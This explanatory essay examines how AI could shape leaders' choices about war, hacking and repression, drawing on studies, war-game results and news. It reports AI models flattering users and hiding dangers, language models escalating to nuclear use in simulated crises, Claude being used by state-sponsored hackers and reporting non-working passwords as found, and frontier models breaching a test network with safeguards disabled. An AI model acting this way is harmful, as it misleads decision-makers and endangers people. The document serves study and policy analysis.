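Mastro objects that officials often lack good information too, and that leaders who receive it may dismiss whatever conflicts with their beliefs. Still, advisers seem to influence leaders. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost (2024) studied records of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and found that aggressive choices became more likely as hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. An AI adviser with a consistent leaning could have a similar effect.

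### How AI could help

An AI model has no career to protect and no prospect of a post in the next government. If it matched the good adviser's accuracy and always reported what it found, the ruler in the example would fall only 2% of the time and would no longer have to choose between a competent adviser and a loyal one. This assumes that nobody has given the model a secret loyalty.

Leaders could also use AI to bypass some of the officials who distort reports. A leader could have a model compare maintenance records with orders for spare parts instead of asking a general whether the tanks work. This would avoid exaggeration by senior officials, but not lies that frightened mechanics had written into the records. A leader could also ask a model basic questions in private to avoid looking weak in front of the generals.

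von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, worries about what this would do for dictators. Democracies have generally been better at processing information and correcting mistakes, while the Soviet Union struggled to plan an economy from the centre. AI could let an autocracy handle huge amounts of information centrally, and a government that ignores privacy could put all its data in one place. Of all the advantages that have helped democracies, von Knebel thinks this one is the most likely to disappear.

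More accurate advice could lead a dictator to start fewer wars or more, depending on whether his generals currently overstate or understate his chances. Suppose he is considering war with ten neighbours and will attack any that he thinks he has more than a 50% chance of beating. His true chance is 80% against three of them and 20% against the other seven, but his generals tell him it is 60% against each, so he attacks all ten. With accurate advice he would spare seven and attack only the three that were weak. If his generals had instead put his chance below 50% against each, he would have attacked none, and accurate advice would have caused three wars.

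### How AI could repeat the problem

AI models can be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering their users at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, although other research has found no preference for more sycophantic models.

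The conflicts in these experiments were personal, such as quarrels with friends. A president has staff who can challenge the model's answer, but may also be more used to being agreed with than most people are.

*Ask don't tell*, an AISI study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased with how certain the user sounded. A leader who types "I am convinced they will surrender within a week" is therefore likely to get worse advice than one who asks how long the enemy could hold out. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. With the leader's permission, staff could build that step into the system.

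An AI adviser has no career to protect, but sycophancy could cancel that advantage. Suppose the AI in the earlier example still reads the situation correctly 90% of the time, but half the time when it detects danger, it reassures the ruler because he sounds confident. His risk rises from 2% to 11%, which is higher than with the honest fool. In this example, the AI does more harm than the fool if it hides more than a third of the dangers it detects.

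Repression can also damage the data that AI learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which people who fear punishment hide their views, so the training data are less informative and the AI performs worse. The research tested AI used for censorship, not for military advice. The problem would probably be greatest when a ruler asked about his own people or army. A model could still learn a lot about the enemy from foreign newspapers and satellite images, unless officials removed them.

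Officials will choose the model, its instructions and the documents it can search. A defence minister who wants to please the ruler could leave out pessimistic reports, or ask the same question ten times and pass on the most encouraging answer. Even honest officials could bias the advice. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub studied 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises and found that what information advisers gave and how certain they sounded depended on their posts. Some concentrated on military strength, which is easier to assess than an enemy's political intentions. A model with only the defence ministry's files might likewise provide an accurate count of the enemy's tanks but little information about whether the enemy would surrender.

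An AI adviser may help most where people are already free to disagree with the leader, because they can check its advice and report its mistakes. The leaders with the worst information may be the least likely to allow such disagreement. Putin reportedly ignored experts who did not support his plan to invade Ukraine, and he could have ignored an AI adviser just as easily.

### Language models in simulated crises

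*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which five language models ran imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual safety training and that companies would not normally sell as an assistant. The five models are now several generations old.

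Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared how language models and 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in 2026. Their goals, in order of priority, were to protect American sailors, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group, and avoid escalation. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive, and their answers depended heavily on details of the scenario. Telling a model to play a team of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths made little difference, which suggests that the models were poor at simulating how different people would behave.

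Users may be able to reduce this aggression. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier war game with two simple, non-technical changes and found much less escalation. How much a model escalates therefore depends partly on how it is used, and an official who wanted a more aggressive adviser could presumably change the instructions to get one.

### Payne's nuclear games

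In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

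The middle three columns show the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation. The last two leave out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
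| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it counts every choice at or above that level, and some of the higher options were only threats. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. The mildest option they chose, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of actions.

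GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it played cautiously and lost. In games with a known final turn, its typical peak of escalation rose from signalling with nuclear forces to threatening strategic strikes. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look much safer than it was. The win rates are weaker evidence, since a player with an even chance of winning each game would lose four in a row about 6% of the time.

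In the simulation, nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Threats also risked accidents, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. If each such action has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although it had already chosen very extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

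### Why a game may not predict real advice

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually have lost ground. The result was mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, whereas a real country that launched such an attack alone would have to expect retaliation. The models may have been good at winning this game without being inclined to recommend nuclear war to a president.

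The models were also playing characters. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot fully explain their behaviour. This difference is a good reason to think a leader's choice of model matters, but it does not show how any of the models would behave as an adviser.

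No people played Payne's games, so nobody knows whether human players would have escalated less under the same rules. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but real leaders knew that a mistake could kill their own families. Language models and students in war games don't face that risk. The comparison with experts in *Human vs. Machine* is more useful, although its models are older and its crisis did not start with a nuclear threat.

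Newer models may also behave differently. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models than the ones Payne tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on a wider range of situations, covering arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. That range is closer to what a leader might ask about, since most decisions about nuclear weapons are not made during a crisis.

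### Leaders and staffs who already use AI

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether he should consider the opposite view, which is a sensible way to limit sycophancy. His office said he did not share sensitive information. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither case involved war, and there is no public evidence that the answers changed a policy.

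Suspicions that officials have used AI advice are easier to find than proof. In April 2025, people noticed that several chatbots suggested a formula for tariffs much like the one the White House had just used. This does not show that officials asked a chatbot, because the formula was simple enough to think of without one.

In October 2025 a senior American general in South Korea said he was using a chatbot to help him make decisions. Two months later, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models. American commanders reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles in the 2026 war against Iran. None of this shows whether a model's advice reached the president, or whether he would have decided differently without it.

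AI could influence a president who never uses it. If an analyst asks a model to summarise 200 intelligence reports and the summary leaves out the two that contradict the rest, the president may get a misleading briefing without knowing that AI was involved.

### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could randomly assign experienced officials to play the same crisis with no AI, with an ordinary model or with one trained to be less sycophantic. Some officials should play a leader who can punish advisers, since an experiment in which everyone speaks freely would miss the problem of dictators whose advisers are afraid to be candid. The rules should not automatically reward escalation. The researchers should measure how accurate each team's beliefs were as well as how aggressively it acted, since a team that avoids every war because it overestimates every enemy has not received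 good advice.

Historical crises are a poor test of AI advice because their outcomes are probably in the models' training data. Governments could instead ask models and human analysts to forecast current disputes, such as whether a neighbour will mobilise its army within three months, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. They could also ask a model twice how likely an attack is to succeed, once saying that the president favours the attack and once saying that the president opposes it. If the model's estimate is 70% in the first case and 40% in the second, it is at least partly based on the president's stated view.

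Only records of real decisions can show whether leaders listen to AI advice. Governments would have to record the model's advice, what the staff passed on and what the leader then did, and eventually let historians see those records. Cold War records allowed Jost to study this question for human advisers. Democracies might open such records after a few decades, but a dictator has little reason to keep them, so the evidence will probably be weakest for the leaders whose decisions cause the most concern.

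## What AI adds to armed attack and cyberattack

A leader who decides to attack still has to find people to carry out the attack and withstand the political backlash if they die. AI in weapons and hacking tools could reduce that backlash. It could also make events move too fast for anyone to stop them.

### What casualties cost a leader

Mueller (1973), in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold:

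support = a − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

Here a is a constant for each war. By this rule, a president's support would be only about 4.5 points higher if casualties were halved, so replacing a few infantry units with machines would make little difference. With 10 casualties instead of 10,000, support would be 45 points higher, but a government could keep casualties that low only by sending very few people.

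The rule leaves out what people think a war is achieving. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2006) found in *Success Matters* that Americans tolerated deaths in Iraq much better when they expected their side to win, so a failing war might become unpopular even if drones did most of the fighting. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) ran survey experiments with Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and concluded that drones affect support, but in nuanced ways.

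Long before AI, rich countries could fight with few casualties of their own. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. But aircraft can't occupy a city, so leaders who wanted territory still had to risk soldiers. AI would do most to make war politically easier if machines could seize and hold ground. Ukrainian units have taken a few positions with ground robots, but controlling a hostile city is much harder.

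Low risk to soldiers can also weaken a legal check. An American law from 1973 requires the president to end involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. When that deadline passed during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little danger. The campaign continued for months. Crewed aircraft did much of the bombing, so the case shows that a president can continue a war without congressional approval when American forces face little risk, however the military keeps that risk low.

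Drones may make a first use of force more tempting, but they may also make retaliation less likely when one is shot down. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals respond to the loss of an aircraft, and they retaliated less when it had no crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

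Fewer casualties should matter most to leaders who bear a large share of the losses. In the earlier inequality, halving D from 20 to 10 reduces the loss a leader feels by 4 if the leader's share, s, is 0.4, but by only 0.5 if s is 0.05. By mid-2025 the British government estimated that Russia had suffered about a million casualties in Ukraine, and Putin was still in power. A ruler like him might value autonomous weapons mainly as a substitute for recruits. When Russia called up reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country.

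Researchers could test whether governments use force more often when it is cheaper and less risky by comparing how one government handles similar disputes before and after it acquires uncrewed weapons. They would have to count strikes that replaced riskier operations separately from strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

### Drones in Ukraine and a new American command

When both sides have drones, the attacker's soldiers are not safe. By most estimates, drones caused the majority of battlefield casualties in Ukraine in 2025, and many of the dead were Russian.

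People still flew most of these drones and chose their targets. AI mainly took over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Bondar (2025) studied this in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She put the success rate at 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with AI guidance. At the midpoints of those ranges, AI guidance reduces the number of drones a unit needs for each hit from about seven to one or two.

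The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo, dated 30 November, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The deadlines concern organisation, careers and purchasing and do not change who approves a strike.

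Congress has to authorise a command of this type, which gives legislators a chance to set limits. But according to the memo, without new legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The more of the command that starts work without a vote, the weaker this check will be.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent notes that France eventually won the war.

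### Targets faster than people can check them

Before 2021, Israeli analysts produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During that year's war, an AI system produced 100 a day, according to Aviv Kochavi, who then commanded the army.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although a sample had shown that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

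If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of them would have been wrong. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of mistaken killings, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. Commanders, not the software, decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept.

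AI may greatly reduce the number of people a military needs for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes exercises in which about 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, matched the targeting work of a staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With the smaller staff, a leader who ordered an unlawful campaign would have far fewer people who might object or tell a journalist. Maven was less accurate than soldiers, however. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow. Newer versions are probably more accurate.

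A more accurate targeting system can still kill more people by mistake if it finds more targets. Suppose human analysts find 10 targets a week and get 10% wrong, while an AI system finds 100 a week and gets 5% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from one a week to five.

Armies could show how well human review works by adding known errors to the target list and recording how often reviewers catch them. For a random sample of strikes, they could also publish how long the review took and what investigators later found. Without such figures, a promise that a human approves every strike is little evidence of careful review.

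### When automated forces react to each other

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The software had misidentified the British jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. The governments could treat the deaths as accidents because the aircraft were friendly, but an enemy might have taken them for a deliberate attack.

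The larger fear is an exchange of attacks that keeps escalating. Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is r times as strong. After ten replies, the attacks are r¹⁰ times as strong as the first, which is about six times if r is 1.2 and about a tenth if r is 0.8. Automation could be dangerous even if it didn't change r, because faster replies would give leaders less time to stop a growing exchange. Ten replies take ten days if each takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute.

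Financial markets provide a real example. On 6 May 2010, with computers doing much of the trading, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges then strengthened the rules that halt trading after a sudden fall. Rival armies have no shared authority that could halt a battle, though governments could agree on one through a hotline or the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

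There is little evidence that automated forces would cause unintended escalation in a real conflict by reacting to each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study (Wong et al., 2020), describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Language models have also escalated simulated crises, though the rules sometimes rewarded them for it. But no war is known to have begun this way, and commanders can program weapons to hold fire as easily as to fire back. Researchers would learn more from records of close encounters between uncrewed aircraft or ships, including how often a person intervened and how long that took.

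### Nuclear and biological weapons

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. Other countries cannot inspect the systems to confirm that these governments are following it. The principle also covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse the satellite data that lead a president to believe missiles are on the way. If the analysis were wrong, a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide would have little chance to find the mistake.

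Keeping a human in control of weapons also doesn't prevent that person from misusing them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so keeping a human in charge of that decision means keeping the president in charge. The officers who carry out the order could still refuse it if they thought it was illegal, which is a reason to keep humans further down the chain of command as well.

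A state biological weapons programme needs many scientists who can keep a secret. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its programme despite signing the treaty that bans such weapons, and the treaty still has no inspectors. AI could reduce the number of specialists a ruler needs. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) lists weapons development among the possible misuses of civilian AI, but finds that experts disagree about how likely and severe such dangers are. States with experienced scientists would gain less from AI than amateurs would. A leader would also have to consider that an epidemic could spread to their own country, which raises D. There is no public evidence that any state has used AI in a biological weapons programme.

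### How much AI does in state hacking

Hacking already needs few people and rarely gets any of the attacker's own people killed, so AI may do more to increase the number of attacks a government can run at once than to make its leader more willing to attack.

The best-known case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work of breaking in, from reconnaissance to preparing data for theft, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Few of the attempted break-ins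 succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude listed as found did not work.

Since the AI did most of the work, the operators could pursue more targets, but the percentage does not show how many they would have reached without the AI, or what Chinese leaders knew. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing both that its model is capable and that it catches abuse.

By November 2026, Google was describing Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and move through networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Google also described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, in which Russian-speaking hackers used a system named exploit_agent. Such tools work faster but less stealthily, leaving plenty of traces, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking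 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The attack is evidence about the technology, but the hackers' language does not show that they worked for the Kremlin.

AI also helps people without state backing. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, but also a group of Chinese undergraduates producing hacking tools. Otto (2026) concludes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill. Leaders of small states could therefore hire or train a capable unit much more easily. They could also deny responsibility more convincingly, because a sophisticated attack would no longer suggest that a major power was behind it.

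### AISI's hardest simulated network

AISI builds simulated company networks to see how far AI models can get without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a small and weakly defended network, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

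| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

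Real networks may be harder to break into. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might have noticed the intrusion hours before it succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of the medium challenges, 30%, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

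A model's safeguards are less reassuring when the attacker is a government. AISI, which is part of the British government, obtained both models with their safeguards disabled for testing. A president with enough influence over a developer might get the same access for an intelligence agency.

Money would not be much of an obstacle either. Attacking 10,000 networks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would take about $1.7 million. If only 1% of the attacks succeeded against real defenders, the attacker would still have broken into 100 organisations. But the other 9,900 attempts could raise a lot of alarms, and a leader who wanted a surprise attack on one power grid might prefer a few patient experts. AISI could find out how much the alarms matter by repeating the test with human defenders who do not know when the attack will begin.

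### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for North Korea's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A theft from a company can therefore threaten people in South Korea or Japan.

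The hackers who stole from Binance needed patience more than advanced AI. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an employee looking for an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and hid malicious code in an interview assignment. In October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, then drained the money through one of those computers.

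Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's own AI. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The hackers may have used AI in ways that investigators did not see, for example to make the fake recruiter more convincing. But the theft is a reason not to assume that every large cyberattack by a state is a product of AI. NotPetya did enormous damage without it. The theft also suggests that companies create new ways in for attackers when they give AI tools access to their systems.

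### Whether defenders gain as much

The AI tools that help attackers find software flaws also help developers find and fix them. In autumn 2026, the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He also warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

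Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers have the advantage because they can use AI more freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) traces his argument to the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. A hacker can let an AI agent try anything, but a hospital has to ask whether an automatic repair might switch off a ventilator, who will pay for the repair and who will take the blame.

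In September the NCSC had seen record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, so basic precautions would still have helped. Some of the increase may come from existing hackers who switched to AI tools, so counting only AI-assisted attacks cannot show how many extra attacks there were. The total number of serious break-ins and the time organisations take to discover them would be better measures. The agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but not to change their goals (NCSC, 2026, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*). If so, the first leaders to watch are those who already order cyberattacks.

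Cheap drones have helped invaded countries as well as invaders. Ukraine began the war with almost no navy, but it used missiles and uncrewed boats to sink or damage about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In June 2025 it used 117 small drones smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. A leader who expects losses like these has less reason to attack.

Defence can still cost far more than attack. A long-range drone of the kind Russia sends against Ukrainian cities costs roughly $35,000, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, but it needed time, factories and foreign money to develop them. Armenian forces had much less of all three in 2020, when Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many of their tanks and air defences during the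 44-day war in Nagorno-Karabakh.

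## Surveillance, repression and propaganda carried abroad

A leader can also harm people abroad without attacking the country they live in. Governments threaten their own exiles, publish propaganda for foreign readers and let companies sell surveillance equipment to other rulers. None of this puts soldiers at risk, so it usually does almost no harm at home. Governments did all of this before advanced AI existed, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributes.

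### The trade in surveillance

The best-studied product is facial recognition software, which compares faces on street cameras with a police database. Companies often sell it as part of a "smart city" package. Segun and colleagues report that police in Uganda said their cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists there worried that the police would also use the cameras against the opposition, and activists in Zimbabwe had the same worry about cameras in Bulawayo.

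Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Whether autocracies buy more depends on the comparison. These are the average numbers of deals per country among the 100 largest economies:

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
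|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI in total, but they tend to be richer and to buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Weak democracies and autocracies were about 3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from a given country than their other purchases would suggest. The difference was 22 points for purchases from China, though with a wide margin of error (roughly 2 to 42), and was not clear for purchases from the United States.

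In weak democracies and autocracies, a large increase in unrest (one standard deviation) also went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technology. The result is only borderline statistically significant, and the unrest might not have caused the purchases, since a ruler planning a crackdown might provoke protests and order cameras in the same year.

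It is less clear that the cameras keep rulers in power. One of 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought less. A gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 11% of the time even if the purchases made no difference. Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair where these purchases were higher, but they think the purchases and the less fair elections may both result from a ruler's wider effort to tighten control.

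That interpretation supports the argument that buyers drive the trade more than any plan in Beijing does, and rulers who want to watch protesters may simply choose products for their quality and price. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, and receiving Chinese aid did not make a country more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. When these governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, it was also associated with a decline in the quality of elections, though this estimate is less certain.

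The exporting government can affect what is for sale. Chinese police forces bought facial recognition to suppress unrest at home. Companies that won police contracts gained data that helped them improve their products, and they then became more likely to export. Beijing may also subsidise sales to friendly autocrats. Beraja and colleagues could not test this, but records of loans and losing bids would help. If rulers who could not get Chinese systems bought similar ones elsewhere, export limits by one country would protect few people.

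No public evidence shows that Xi Jinping ordered these sales to spread repression. The ruler who buys the cameras is more directly responsible for how the police use them, much as Mao was for adopting Lysenko's farming methods. The data also stop in 2021, before governments could connect cameras to today's general-purpose models.

### Pursuing exiles

Transnational repression is a government's surveillance, intimidation or violence against people who live in other countries. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, counts the physical cases, such as assassinations, abductions and forced returns. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad.

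The 2025 total was lower than the 160 incidents Freedom House recorded for 2024 in *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025). The count leaves out hacking, online threats and pressure on relatives, which are the tactics AI seems most likely to help with, so the lower total does not mean that exiles became safer.

Physical repression often depends on help from the country where the exile lives. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up about three-quarters of the 2025 incidents. In February 2025, Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, where the government persecutes their mostly Muslim minority. A Thai minister said this had helped avoid Chinese retaliation. Kenya admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye, who had come to Nairobi for a book launch. Better software would have made little difference in either case, because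 both relied on the host government's help.

Threatening relatives needs even less technology. CIVICUS Lens cites interviews with 105 Chinese exiles by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad.

#### Hacking that does not need AI

The best-known spying case involved Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that lets its operator see everything on a phone. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told Canadian legislators how Saudi intelligence used it to listen to Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada, for months. Abdulaziz was a confidant of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto research group that discovered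 the hack. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International later found Pegasus on the phones of several other people close to Khashoggi.

AI is not a fundamental part of the Pegasus spyware, as Harrison and Wisniak (2026) acknowledge in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*. Spyware had spread widely before today's AI models. An American intelligence assessment found that at least 74 countries contracted for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*. Attackers can also exploit software that exiles trust. Citizen Lab's *Digital Transnational Repression* describes a case in which hijacked Uyghur-language software delivered malware to senior members of the World Uyghur Congress.

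Simple deception can work too. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) traces two groups that sent deceptive emails to get into people's accounts. One targeted Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists, often by posing as someone they knew or as a technology company sending a security alert. The other targeted journalists who covered Chinese repression abroad, posing as invented sources with stories to offer. It put a lot of effort into these characters but often made technical mistakes.

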